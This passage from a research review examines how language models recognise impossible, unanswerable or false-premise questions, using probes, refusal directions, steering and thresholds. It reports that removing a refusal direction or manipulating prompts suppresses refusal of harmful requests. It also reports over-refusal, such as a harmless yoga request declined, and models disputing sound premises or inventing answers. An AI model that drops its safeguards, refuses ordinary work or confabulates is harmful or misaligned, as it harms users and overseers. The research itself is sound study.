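*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests models that carry out tasks with tools, where abstaining means not acting. Average scores were 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 53.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 52.5% for GPT-5.5, compared with 33.0% for the much older GPT-4o. OpenAI's models did not improve steadily, as GPT-5.1 scored lower (40.6%) than GPT-5 (49.6%).

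In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight recent models answered multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the right option either present or replaced by a wrong one. When the right option was present, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of the questions and OpenAI's newer Astra on 63.0%. Removing the right option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Astra had the largest increase, 11.1 points, so most of its abstentions had little to do with whether the right option was there.

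Some of the abstentions may still have been sensible, because a model that doesn't know the answer has reason to abstain even when the right option is listed. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) makes the related criticism that AbstentionBench classes questions only as answerable or unanswerable, with no category for maths problems that have an answer but are too hard for the model.

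## Impossible maths and code, and the separate direction for refusal

Du and Hu tested models on requests that break a rule of maths or of the Python programming language, such as 84 ÷ 0. Nobody can sensibly assume a value for 84 ÷ 0, unlike a missing number, where a reader can often defend an assumption. Du and Hu conclude that the models have a signal that the request is impossible, but it doesn't reach whatever makes them decline, and that this explains the answers better than a failure to recognise the impossibility. Their evidence that the signal exists is strong, but their account of how it fails to lead to a refusal is less secure.

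### Pairs that differ in one respect

Du and Hu had a language model write 800 pairs of maths prompts and 800 pairs of code prompts, and used programs to check them. Both prompts in a pair involve the same operation, but only one has an answer. The maths prompts cover 16 kinds of impossibility, including the square root of −9 among the real numbers, the inverse of a matrix that has none, and the sum of a series that grows without limit. The code prompts cover eight kinds, such as adding a number to a piece of text. Questions that are merely hard, such as those about very large but computable numbers, don't count as impossible. The possible and impossible prompts are similar in length, so length alone distinguishes them no better than chance (AUROC 0.498).

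For each prompt, Du and Hu recorded the hidden state at the last token, before the model had written any of its reply. They found the 100 directions along which the hidden states for possible prompts vary most, and removed those directions from every hidden state. They then took the difference between the averages of what remained for impossible and possible prompts. This difference is their recognition direction. They scored each new prompt by the cosine similarity between its reduced hidden state and this direction. For two vectors a and b, cosine similarity is

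cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The mean AUROC was 0.939 across 11 chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, each tested on maths and on code. The 22 results ranged from 0.841 to 0.993, and even the smallest model scored 0.880 on maths.

Removing the shared variation made a limited difference, since the mean was already 0.907 without that step. Du and Hu also tried a more flexible linear classifier on four combinations of model and dataset, and in three of them it did at least as well on the full hidden states as on the reduced ones. The gain from removing the variation therefore doesn't show where the signal is in the hidden state.

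In Du and Hu's tests, the direction separated impossible questions from possible ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but hard possible questions from easy ones with an AUROC of only 0.61, so it is also not just a measure of difficulty. In a small pilot with a Llama model, they sampled ten answers to each maths question and measured how much the answers disagreed in meaning. This disagreement predicted impossibility with an AUROC of only 0.625, while a probe of the hidden states scored 0.841 on the same questions.

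The probe separated some categories relatively badly, including those of Du and Hu's two main examples, the cotangent of −540° and the invalid line of Python. In an earlier set of eight models, AUROC was 0.67 to 0.87 for undefined trigonometric functions and 0.63 to 0.89 for the type of Python error in the example, compared with at least 0.97 for division by zero in both maths and code. A model that returns 0 for the cotangent may therefore have a weaker signal than the average suggests.

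### The direction for refusing harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so models already have one mechanism for declining. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this mechanism in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions and tested the resulting directions by steering. Adding the best direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests, so the models rely on it to refuse.

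Du and Hu reasoned that if models declined impossible requests through the same mechanism as safety refusals, the recognition direction should point roughly the same way as the safety-refusal direction. The mean cosine similarity between the two was 0.087 (range 0.020 to 0.130), so they are nearly at right angles.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because unrelated directions are nearly at right angles by default. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero. Harmfulness and impossibility are different properties, so their directions would not normally resemble each other. But Du and Hu's similarities are 2 to 13 times their random baseline, so the two directions are slightly but consistently related.

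The result also depends on removing the variation that possible prompts share. Without this removal, the mean similarity between the two directions rises to 0.240, and in Gemma 3 4B it reaches 0.53 on maths and 0.78 on code. Du and Hu report that on average 81% of this higher similarity comes from the removed part, which they interpret as topic, format and sentence structure. When they apply the removal to both directions instead of one, the mean is 0.097. In case single directions are too crude, they also compare sets of 5 to 10 directions, and find that at least 96% of the safety-refusal direction still lies outside the set for impossibility.

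But the removed part does carry some information about impossibility. A probe that reads only this part separates possible from impossible prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.890, and the safety-refusal direction alone separates them on maths with a mean AUROC of 0.834. Because the similarities between the full directions are all positive, impossible prompts must on average lie further towards refusal than possible ones, though perhaps not far enough to trigger a refusal.

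Du and Hu then compared six chat models with base models to test whether safety training had created the separation. The recognition direction already worked in the base models, with a mean AUROC of 0.977 on maths, and its similarity to the safety direction was on average only 0.037 lower than in the chat models. The recognition signal therefore seems to come from pretraining, as Ferrando and colleagues suggested for the recognition of names. The low similarity is harder to interpret, because a base model has little or no trained refusal and its safety direction mainly separates harmful text from harmless text. The low similarity there shows that the model represents harmfulness and impossibility differently, but it doesn't yet show that a refusal mechanism ignores impossibility.

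### About half the replies point out the problem

Du and Hu also computed a behaviour direction in four models. This is the difference between the average hidden states for impossible prompts where the model pointed out the problem, for example by calling a value undefined, and for impossible prompts that it answered anyway. In their six main combinations of model and dataset, the behaviour direction had a mean similarity of 0.40 to the recognition direction and 0.08 to the safety-refusal direction.

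Across all eight combinations, the models pointed out the problem on 184 of 386 impossible prompts (48%). None of the replies was an explicit refusal such as "I cannot answer" or "this is unanswerable". Du and Hu treat the lack of such phrases as further evidence that the signal doesn't reach the refusal mechanism. However, "undefined" is the right reply to 84 ÷ 0 and a better one than "I can't answer that", so a model may not need the refusal mechanism to reply correctly.

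The counts also allow a check on whether the models had a signal when they failed. The AUROC for all impossible prompts is a weighted average of the AUROC for those the model flagged as impossible and the AUROC for those it answered. Qwen3-8B flagged 24 of 48 impossible maths prompts, and its overall AUROC on maths was 0.992. Even if the flagged prompts all scored a perfect 1, the answered ones must average at least

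(0.992 − 0.5 × 1) / 0.5 = 0.984.

For Mistral-7B, which flagged 29 of 50 and had an AUROC of 0.909, the same calculation gives at least 0.78. This assumes that the sample of about 50 prompts is typical of the full set. If so, Qwen3-8B had a signal that a probe could read on nearly every impossible maths prompt it answered. That would be better evidence on this point than most of the studies of missing information provide.

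The signal may still have been weaker on those prompts. The similarity between the recognition and behaviour directions was positive in all eight combinations, though in three the 95% confidence interval included zero. A positive similarity means that the flagged prompts lay further along the recognition direction, on average, than the answered ones. Some of the errors may therefore be partly failures of detection, as with Slobodkin and colleagues' questions about passages.

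The prompts may also have encouraged models to answer. Every maths and code prompt began with "Answer concisely:", which favours a bare number over an explanation, and none included the option to report that a request was invalid.

### Pushing along the recognition direction

To test whether the recognition direction affects behaviour, Du and Hu steered the same four models. They added the direction on possible prompts that the model had answered, to see whether it would flag them as invalid. They subtracted it on impossible prompts that the model had flagged, to see whether it would answer them. For comparison, they repeated both tests with a random direction of the same size.

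The table gives the share of replies that changed, minus the share that changed with the random direction, in percentage points. Each figure is for the best of four steering strengths.

| Model | Maths: flags possible requests | Maths: answers impossible requests | Code: flags possible requests | Code: answers impossible requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
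| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Only Mistral-7B changed by more than 30 points on both maths and code, both when Du and Hu added the direction and when they subtracted it. On maths, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-8B passed 30 points only when they subtracted it, and Qwen3-14B didn't reach 30 points either way. Some groups were small, and Gemma's 40-point change on code was a net change in 6 of 15 replies. Du and Hu also chose the best strength after seeing the results, which will have raised all the figures somewhat.

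Strong steering often produced repetitive nonsense, which Du and Hu counted as no change. They suggest that steering works if the push needed to change the reply is smaller than the push that breaks the model. Mistral-7B tolerated larger pushes than the other models, along both the recognition direction and random directions. Du and Hu proposed this explanation after seeing the results and present it only as a correlation.

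The steering strengths were 5 to 40 times the standard deviation of the hidden states along the direction. If that standard deviation was calculated over equal numbers of possible and impossible prompts, as it appears to have been, the gap between the averages for the two kinds of prompt can't be more than twice the standard deviation. Even the weakest steering was therefore larger than that gap, so the results don't show that the direction affects the model at the strengths that occur naturally.

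Du and Hu also steered 16 models towards recognition on the impossible prompts, which is closer to what a developer would want. At the best strength for each model, wrong answers fell by an average of 13 percentage points on maths and 9 on code. This test used a cruder automatic measure and did not subtract the effect of a random direction. If a model failed only because its signal was slightly too weak, steering this strong should correct more of the errors, so the modest improvement gives some support to the routing account. Garbled replies at high strengths could also explain why the improvement was modest.

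The labels are another source of uncertainty. A language model helped judge whether each reply pointed out the problem, and the first author reviewed uncertain cases but not every reply. A second check of Mistral-7B's code replies rejected 10 of 37 apparent changes, often because the model had given an ordinary answer and then added an irrelevant warning about errors. The best effect in that test stayed at 35 points. Of the 24 effects that Du and Hu measured, 17 were smaller with the new labels than with an earlier keyword search. No second check changed the labels for Qwen3-8B, but Du and Hu report that their conclusion holds without that model.

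Steering almost never produced explicit refusals. In 47 of the 48 steering conditions where Du and Hu could measure them, the increase over a random direction was 5 points or less. The recognition direction therefore isn't just a direction for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I do not know".

The effect did not carry over clearly to questions whose answer is missing from a passage. Adding the direction made models flag answerable questions 4 to 24 points more often than adding a random direction did, which is below the 30 points that Du and Hu require for a strong result. They couldn't properly test subtracting it, because the four unaltered models had flagged only 0, 1, 2 and 4 of the unanswerable questions. In the test with 16 models, wrong answers fell by 0.4 points. Du and Hu therefore limit their claim to formal impossibility. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it gave a passage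 and a question, ended with "Answer:" and never mentioned abstaining. Lavi and colleagues used prompts that allowed models to abstain, and they could greatly change how often models abstained on such questions.

### Separate directions and shared control

In their routing account, Du and Hu claim that models often answer even when a signal of impossibility is present, and the AUROCs and reply counts support this. They also claim that this happens because safety refusal uses a different direction, but other research on refusal makes that explanation doubtful.

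Recognising harm and refusing are separate even in most models that refuse harmful requests properly. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety in several languages, reviews work in which Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal and showed that each has its own effect. A manipulated prompt can suppress the refusal while the signal of harm remains. Finding separate directions therefore doesn't show that the connection between recognition and refusal has failed, because the directions are also separate where that connection usually works.

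Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because a model's later layers can combine them in ways that cosine similarity doesn't capture. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing one refusal direction changed how strongly the model represented another at right angles to it.

The clearest demonstration comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), which derived 11 directions from different reasons for not complying, including harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to right angles. Yet steering along almost any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. Before steering, the model refused half of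 the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones in the test set. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests raised these shares to 92% and 94%, and the main safety direction raised both to 100%. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. For instance, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

Exceptions included Qwen 7B, where steering along the direction for incomplete requests left refusals at about 50%. The steering strengths were also high enough to make models refuse nearly everything, which could hide differences that matter at normal levels. The results still show that two directions with a low cosine similarity can lead to the same behaviour.

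Joad and colleagues also found that models can decline requests through mechanisms other than safety refusal. When they removed the safety direction, models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Du and Hu describe safety refusal and the behaviour direction as two points of comparison, and acknowledge that directions they did not measure could produce abstention.

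Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, obtained nearly the opposite result. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set has one prompt about something fictional or otherwise unsupported, one that is harmful or invades someone's privacy, and an answerable version of each. For each of six models, they found one direction by subtracting the matched answerable prompts from the unsupported ones, and another by doing the same for the unsafe ones. The two directions had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed best.

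In Son and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on unsafe prompts identified unsupported ones with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on unsupported prompts identified unsafe ones with only 58–63%. They propose that a mechanism shared by both kinds of refusal first determines that the model will decline, and that the last layers then determine the reason.

The choice of prompts can explain much of the conflict with Du and Hu. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models declined both problem prompts and answered both answerable ones. Their directions therefore include the coming refusal as well as the reason for it, and the refusal is what the two kinds of problem prompt have in common. Du and Hu's recognition direction comes from prompts that models answered about half the time and never explicitly refused. Models also tend to say "I'm sorry" when asked for a fictional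 person's phone number, much as they do for a real person's private number, whereas the corresponding reply to an impossible sum is "undefined". Models may therefore use the safety-refusal route for some kinds of not-knowing but not others. The distance between the refusal and recognition directions doesn't explain why a model calls one impossible sum undefined and gives a number for the next.

### The same separation in a broader set of questions

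A less formal analysis tested Llama 3.1 8B on the 3,369 questions in SelfAware. By layer 15 of 32, a linear probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds. The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and on 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions were almost unrelated to answerability.

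The unanswerable questions that the model answered also lay slightly further towards the unanswerable end of the direction than those it declined to answer. At face value, this is a purer case of an unused signal than the one in maths and code. Du and Hu, like the earlier studies of passages and trivia, found the opposite order.

The choice of questions may explain some of this. The answerable ones come from trivia and similar datasets, and it is reasonable for a model of this size to abstain on many of them. The unanswerable ones include matters of opinion and speculation about the future, where giving a view can be reasonable. Because the two groups come from different sources, the probe may also partly detect differences in style, a problem that Du and Hu's matched pairs avoid. A small language model labelled which replies were abstentions, and only 15 of its labels were checked by hand.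 The analysis did not include steering, so it can't show whether the answerability signal affects the model's behaviour.

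## Wrong answers and unanswerable questions need different signals

Llama 3.1 8B's abstentions on SelfAware questions hardly correlated with whether the questions were answerable, although a probe could read answerability from its hidden states. The model may not have used that signal, or it may have used a different one, such as whether its answer was likely to be right. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measured both signals on the same questions and found that they diverge.

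### One set of questions, three groups

Wagner gave SelfAware questions to five open chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, usually 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions per model. For each model, the questions fall into three groups: answerable questions it got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions. The models got only 28–42% of the answerable questions right.

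Output confidence here combines the average log-probability of the answer's tokens with how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens. The hidden state comes from the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Wagner trained the same type of linear probe on each, once to separate right answers from wrong ones and once to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The table gives AUROCs.

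| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence, right or wrong | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Output confidence, answerable or not | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state, right or wrong | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state, answerable or not | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Output confidence predicts answerability poorly in all five models, and no better in the larger ones. Hidden states carry information about correctness as well as answerability. In the three largest models, they predict correctness at least as well as output confidence does, which fits Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' finding that correctness can be predicted from the question alone.

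The group averages show why one threshold can't do both jobs. These are for Gemma 2 2B, in standardised units.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability probe | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Unanswerable questions and wrong answers have similar output confidence. A confidence threshold high enough to exclude nearly all of them also discards many right answers, because the groups overlap. On the answerability probe, wrong answers score close to right ones, so a threshold there removes the unanswerable questions but keeps the wrong answers. The other four models show much the same pattern.

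The low AUROCs for output confidence partly reflect how often these models were wrong. Suppose confidence separates right answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.8, and wrong answers from unanswerable questions at chance. A model that gets 28% of the answerable questions right, like Gemma, would then score

0.28 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.58,

close to the 0.56 that Wagner measured. A model that got 90% right would score 0.77 with the same signal. Stronger models could therefore look better on this measure without getting any better at telling wrong answers from unanswerable questions.

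Output confidence also depends on how predictable the text is, whatever its content. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that abstentions have high output confidence. If Wagner's models abstained on some of the unanswerable questions, those replies would have raised the group's average. The 2026 paper also found only a small difference in average token probability between right answers (about 0.90) and wrong ones (about 0.86), with heavy overlap, so output confidence may be a weaker guide to correctness than Wagner's results suggest.

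The answerability probe might group right and wrong answers together only because they had the same label in training. To check, Wagner trained probes on data with no wrong answers. These probes still separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions (AUROC 0.97–0.98), but separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly (0.60–0.70).

A model's decision to answer or abstain can therefore seem faulty because it is based on the signal for the other problem. Suppose a model abstains whenever it has low confidence in its answer. It will answer unanswerable questions whenever it can do so fluently. A researcher whose probe detects that these questions are unanswerable may conclude that the model failed to use information it had. The model 's threshold worked correctly, but it was applied to confidence instead of answerability.

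Wagner's experiments include no steering or erasure, so they don't establish that models decide this way. Slobodkin and colleagues found that Flan-UL2 abstained less often after they erased answerability from its last layer, which also counts against the idea that a model uses only output confidence.

### What the wording gives away

SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, so their vocabulary differs. Wagner trained a classifier on only the words in each question, ignoring their order and using no language model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87. Most of the signal on this benchmark is therefore in the wording, so a near-perfect probe score there is weak evidence that a model represents answerability. This also applies to the earlier probe on Llama.

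To see what remains without those words, Wagner applied the frozen SelfAware probe for Gemma 2 2B to factual questions about invented and real countries. The probe scored 0.76, and one trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Very different kinds of unanswerable question seem to share a modest part of the signal.

Output confidence worked well on the countries, with an AUROC of 0.90, because the model had low confidence when it recognised a name as fictional. It is weak only on questions that a model answers confidently.

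In other tests, Wagner used prompts about capitals, languages and currencies, changing the country but keeping the form of the prompt fixed. Detectors that read hidden states picked out obscure countries such as Nauru with AUROCs of 0.80 to 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.55 for output measures. Nauru does have a language and a currency, so this is evidence about the limits of a model's knowledge, not about whether a question has an answer.

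### False premises in real questions

CREPE is a fairer test, because all its questions come from one Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of them rest on a false premise. Wagner sampled 500 questions with a false premise and 500 without one. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Output confidence, trained probe | 0.50–0.58 |
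| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question | 0.59 |
| Frozen hidden-state probe from SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |
| Hidden-state probe trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.74–0.78 |

The last row shows results for the same kind of direction that Lavi and colleagues used. Hidden states still give the best signal, but it is much weaker than the scores on SelfAware suggested.

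Even this lead may partly reflect wording. Wagner calls the word classifier a bound on what can be predicted from the question's wording, but a classifier that also used word order and meaning might do better. Output confidence was also at a disadvantage, because the prompt asked for an answer in a few words and Wagner cut the answer off after 24 tokens, although these questions normally call for a long explanation.

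Using a signal of this quality to screen out false-premise questions can also screen out most sound ones. Wagner set thresholds meant to keep a model from answering more than 15% of false-premise questions. Four of the five models passed the statistical check for this limit, but they answered only 9–25% of the sound questions in the final test.

### Disputing sound premises as well

By default, models tend to accept the premises of the questions they are asked. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a language model that runs on users' own devices invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises and wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones.

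Telling a model to check a question's premise makes it more likely to dispute sound premises. Wagner gave 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Llama disputed 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound ones. In one reply it claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

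Wagner then gave the instruction only on the 35% of questions that a hidden-state probe rated most doubtful and, for comparison, on a random 35%.

| When the model gets the instruction | Llama: false premises disputed | Llama: sound premises disputed | Qwen: false premises disputed | Qwen: sound premises disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
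| Random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

With equal numbers of false and sound premises, the probe raises the precision of the challenges, meaning the share that are justified, from 56% to 75% for Llama and from 49% to 72% for Qwen. Wagner writes that the probe roughly triples precision, but the gain is smaller by this usual definition. False challenges fall by at least three-quarters, but the models also make over 40% fewer justified ones. Even a justified challenge can give a wrong correction. An automatic check confirmed the correction in only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises.

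False premises are less common in everyday use. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found them in about 13 of 100 questions people had asked chatbots. At that rate, only 16% of Llama's challenges would be justified if it always got the instruction, and 31% if the probe's output determined when it got the instruction.

Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off across four benchmarks. One contains synthetic questions, such as what year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. When they asked Llama 3 8B to judge the presuppositions on this benchmark one at a time, it rejected 96% of the false ones but accepted only 23% of the true ones. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer and larger model with web search, rejected 94% of the false ones and accepted 76% of the true ones.

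Poor detection may not be the only reason models fail to correct false premises. Wang and colleagues also used an automatic method to improve Gemini 3 Flash's prompt for questions about cancer. With the ordinary prompt and no extra passages, the model fully corrected 29% of the false premises and answered every sound question normally. With a prompt tuned only on false-premise questions, it fully corrected 97% of the false premises but answered only 21% of the sound questions normally. A prompt tuned on both kinds of question gave 50% and 96%. With the ordinary prompt, the model may therefore have failed to act on some false premises it could detect, unless the tuning added useful facts about cancer to the prompt tuned on both kinds.

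The phrasing of a question also affects whether a model rejects a false claim. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), the open reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, at medium effort, was 78.8% accurate on false claims at the weakest level of presupposition and 29.6% accurate at the strongest. A model that can reject a claim when asked about it neutrally may accept it when the question presupposes it.

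### Two thresholds and what they guarantee

Wagner's remedy is to answer only if the answerability score and the correctness score, which is based on output confidence, both reach their thresholds. Wagner allowed the system to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable questions that the model would get wrong.

One part of the data trains the scores and sets the thresholds. A second part certifies the error rates, and a third measures how many right answers survive. The certificate uses an exact upper bound for a proportion. If the system answers none of n unanswerable questions in the second part, the bound at 95% confidence is

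1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 0.07 for n = 41. Two such bounds, one for each error, hold together with at least 90% confidence.

For Llama, the system answered none of the 41 unanswerable questions and 3 of the 18 questions that the model got wrong, which gives upper bounds of 0.07 and 0.38 on those rates. It kept 12 of 16 right answers in the final part. A threshold on output confidence alone also met both limits but kept only 5 right answers.

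Two thresholds together met both limits only in Llama and Qwen2.5 14B. Output confidence alone met them in three models, but discarded most right answers. Wagner writes that nothing else passed for the 14B model, but in the published table a threshold on answerability alone also passed. It kept 6 of 17 right answers, compared with 8 for the two thresholds.

Combining the signals into one score worked slightly better for Llama, keeping 13 of the 16. This makes sense because the chance of a right answer depends on both signals, and one threshold on a good estimate of that chance is enough to choose between answering and abstaining. Separate thresholds are useful when the two errors need different limits or different responses, such as correcting a premise in one case and searching for a fact in the other.

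The guarantee covers the two error rates only over new questions of the same kind, for one policy and one pair of limits fixed in advance. It doesn't limit the share of given answers that are bad. Suppose half of 100 questions are unanswerable and a model gets 21 of the other 50 right. If the system keeps three-quarters of the right answers, as it did for Llama, it gives about 16 right answers. At the upper bounds, it could also give about 11 wrong answers and answer 3 or 4 unanswerable questions.

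Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the same data for four of the models. Llama received a certificate in 68 splits and Gemma in 18. When a model received one, it rarely exceeded either limit on the held-out questions.

### An unclear question or an ignorant model

A system should ask the user when the question is unclear and run a search when the model lacks a fact. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) points out that common measures of uncertainty don't distinguish these two cases.

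Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can tell unanswerable questions from questions beyond their abilities. They gave 18 models over 3,500 questions. The models were told to answer, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or reply "Model Uncertain" if it had an answer beyond their abilities. "Model Uncertain" counts as correct on any answerable question that the model fails to answer correctly. The table gives F1 scores for some of the models.

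| Model | Knowledge: flawed question | Knowledge: own ignorance | Reasoning: flawed question | Reasoning: own ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 235B, chat version | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

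Models confused missing information in the question with their own inability to answer it, and vice versa. One problem asks how much chocolate two people made in a day without giving either person's hourly output. Models often introduced symbols for the missing amounts and then attributed the failure to their own inability to work them out. Another question asks which joke somebody removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. This question has a definite answer, but models that didn't know the answer often called the question vague.

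Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning makes models treat every problem as solvable and attribute their failures to the question. The score of 0.0 doesn't establish this. A model would also score badly on recognizing its own ignorance if it gave wrong answers instead of abstaining, which would be a failure to abstain rather than a misattribution. Some questions came from MuSiQue without their passages, so "Data Uncertain" may occasionally have been a reasonable reply to a question labelled answerable.

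Ren and colleagues rewrote maths problems to make some incomplete and others extremely difficult, then trained a small Qwen3 model by rewarding correct answers and correct labels. On reasoning questions, the model's F1 score for recognising its own ignorance rose from 23.3 to 53.5, while its accuracy and its F1 score for recognising flawed questions hardly changed.

Hidden states may contain a separate signal of ambiguity. In *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), clear and ambiguous versions of the same medical questions formed distinct clusters in several layers of Qwen2.5 7B. But the two versions necessarily differ in wording, so this result needs the same controls as SelfAware.

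Su and Cardie (2026) argue in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models recognise ambiguity but fail to act on it. They tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. When asked to answer the questions instead, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. But most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, much as Llama disputed sound premises, so "knowing" is too strong a word.

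Whether a question is ambiguous for a given model may depend on what that model knows. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model may know only one of them. Most existing ambiguity detectors were close to chance at predicting whether a model knew more than one valid answer.

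Their method has the model list possible answers, write a clearer version of the question for each, and answer those versions afresh. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. The model should abstain if no answers remain, answer if one remains, and ask the user if several remain. This policy generally led to better choices than giving models the same rule as an instruction, which again suggests that models need a better signal as well as a better rule.

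The rule is open to question. A model that can answer only for the 2016 film would say "Scarlett Johansson" to someone who meant the 1967 one. If it can detect that there are two films, it should still ask which one the user means. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out interpretations a model can recognise but not answer.

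## Whether models can report their own uncertainty

Models can misreport whether they know something when asked. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives examples. A model correctly named lignite when asked which type of coal is brown and fibrous, but claimed not to know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the same question. On another question, it admitted ignorance when asked directly but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

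An accurate report of uncertainty doesn't show that the model read an internal signal, because the model could have judged the difficulty from the question itself. It could report low confidence on a question about an obscure bishop just because the subject is obscure, as any well-read observer would. The model has privileged access only if its report draws on information about itself that such an observer lacks.

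### Judging an answer and judging a question

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced two measures that researchers still use. They studied Anthropic's models of the time, which had up to 52 billion parameters and mostly had not been trained as chatbots.

P(True) measures a model's confidence in its own answer. After the model answers a question, a new prompt shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)", so the model doesn't have to state a number. For the largest model tested, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

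With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50%, whether or not the answer was right. Adding twenty examples brought the probabilities much closer to the actual share of right answers, but made less difference to how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones. The examples mainly taught the model where to put its estimates on the scale. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped. Disagreement among those answers is a good sign that the model is unsure, but anyone reading the prompt could see it too.

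P(True) is a judgement about the world, such as whether James Monroe was the third US president. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model usually has no explicit way to tell whether it or somebody else wrote the proposed answer. It was also easier for models of every size to judge answers from smaller models than to judge their own.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has proposed any answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They gave the model an extra output for the estimate and trained that output together with the rest of the model, so P(IK) is closer to a probe than to a self-report. They also tried having the model state a percentage in words,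 but dropped this after seeing no major gains on new tasks in early experiments.

The table shows how well P(IK) transferred. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model usually gets the question right and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and estimating 50% for every question scores 0.25.

| Test task | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Trained on trivia only: Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Trained on four tasks: Brier |
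|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
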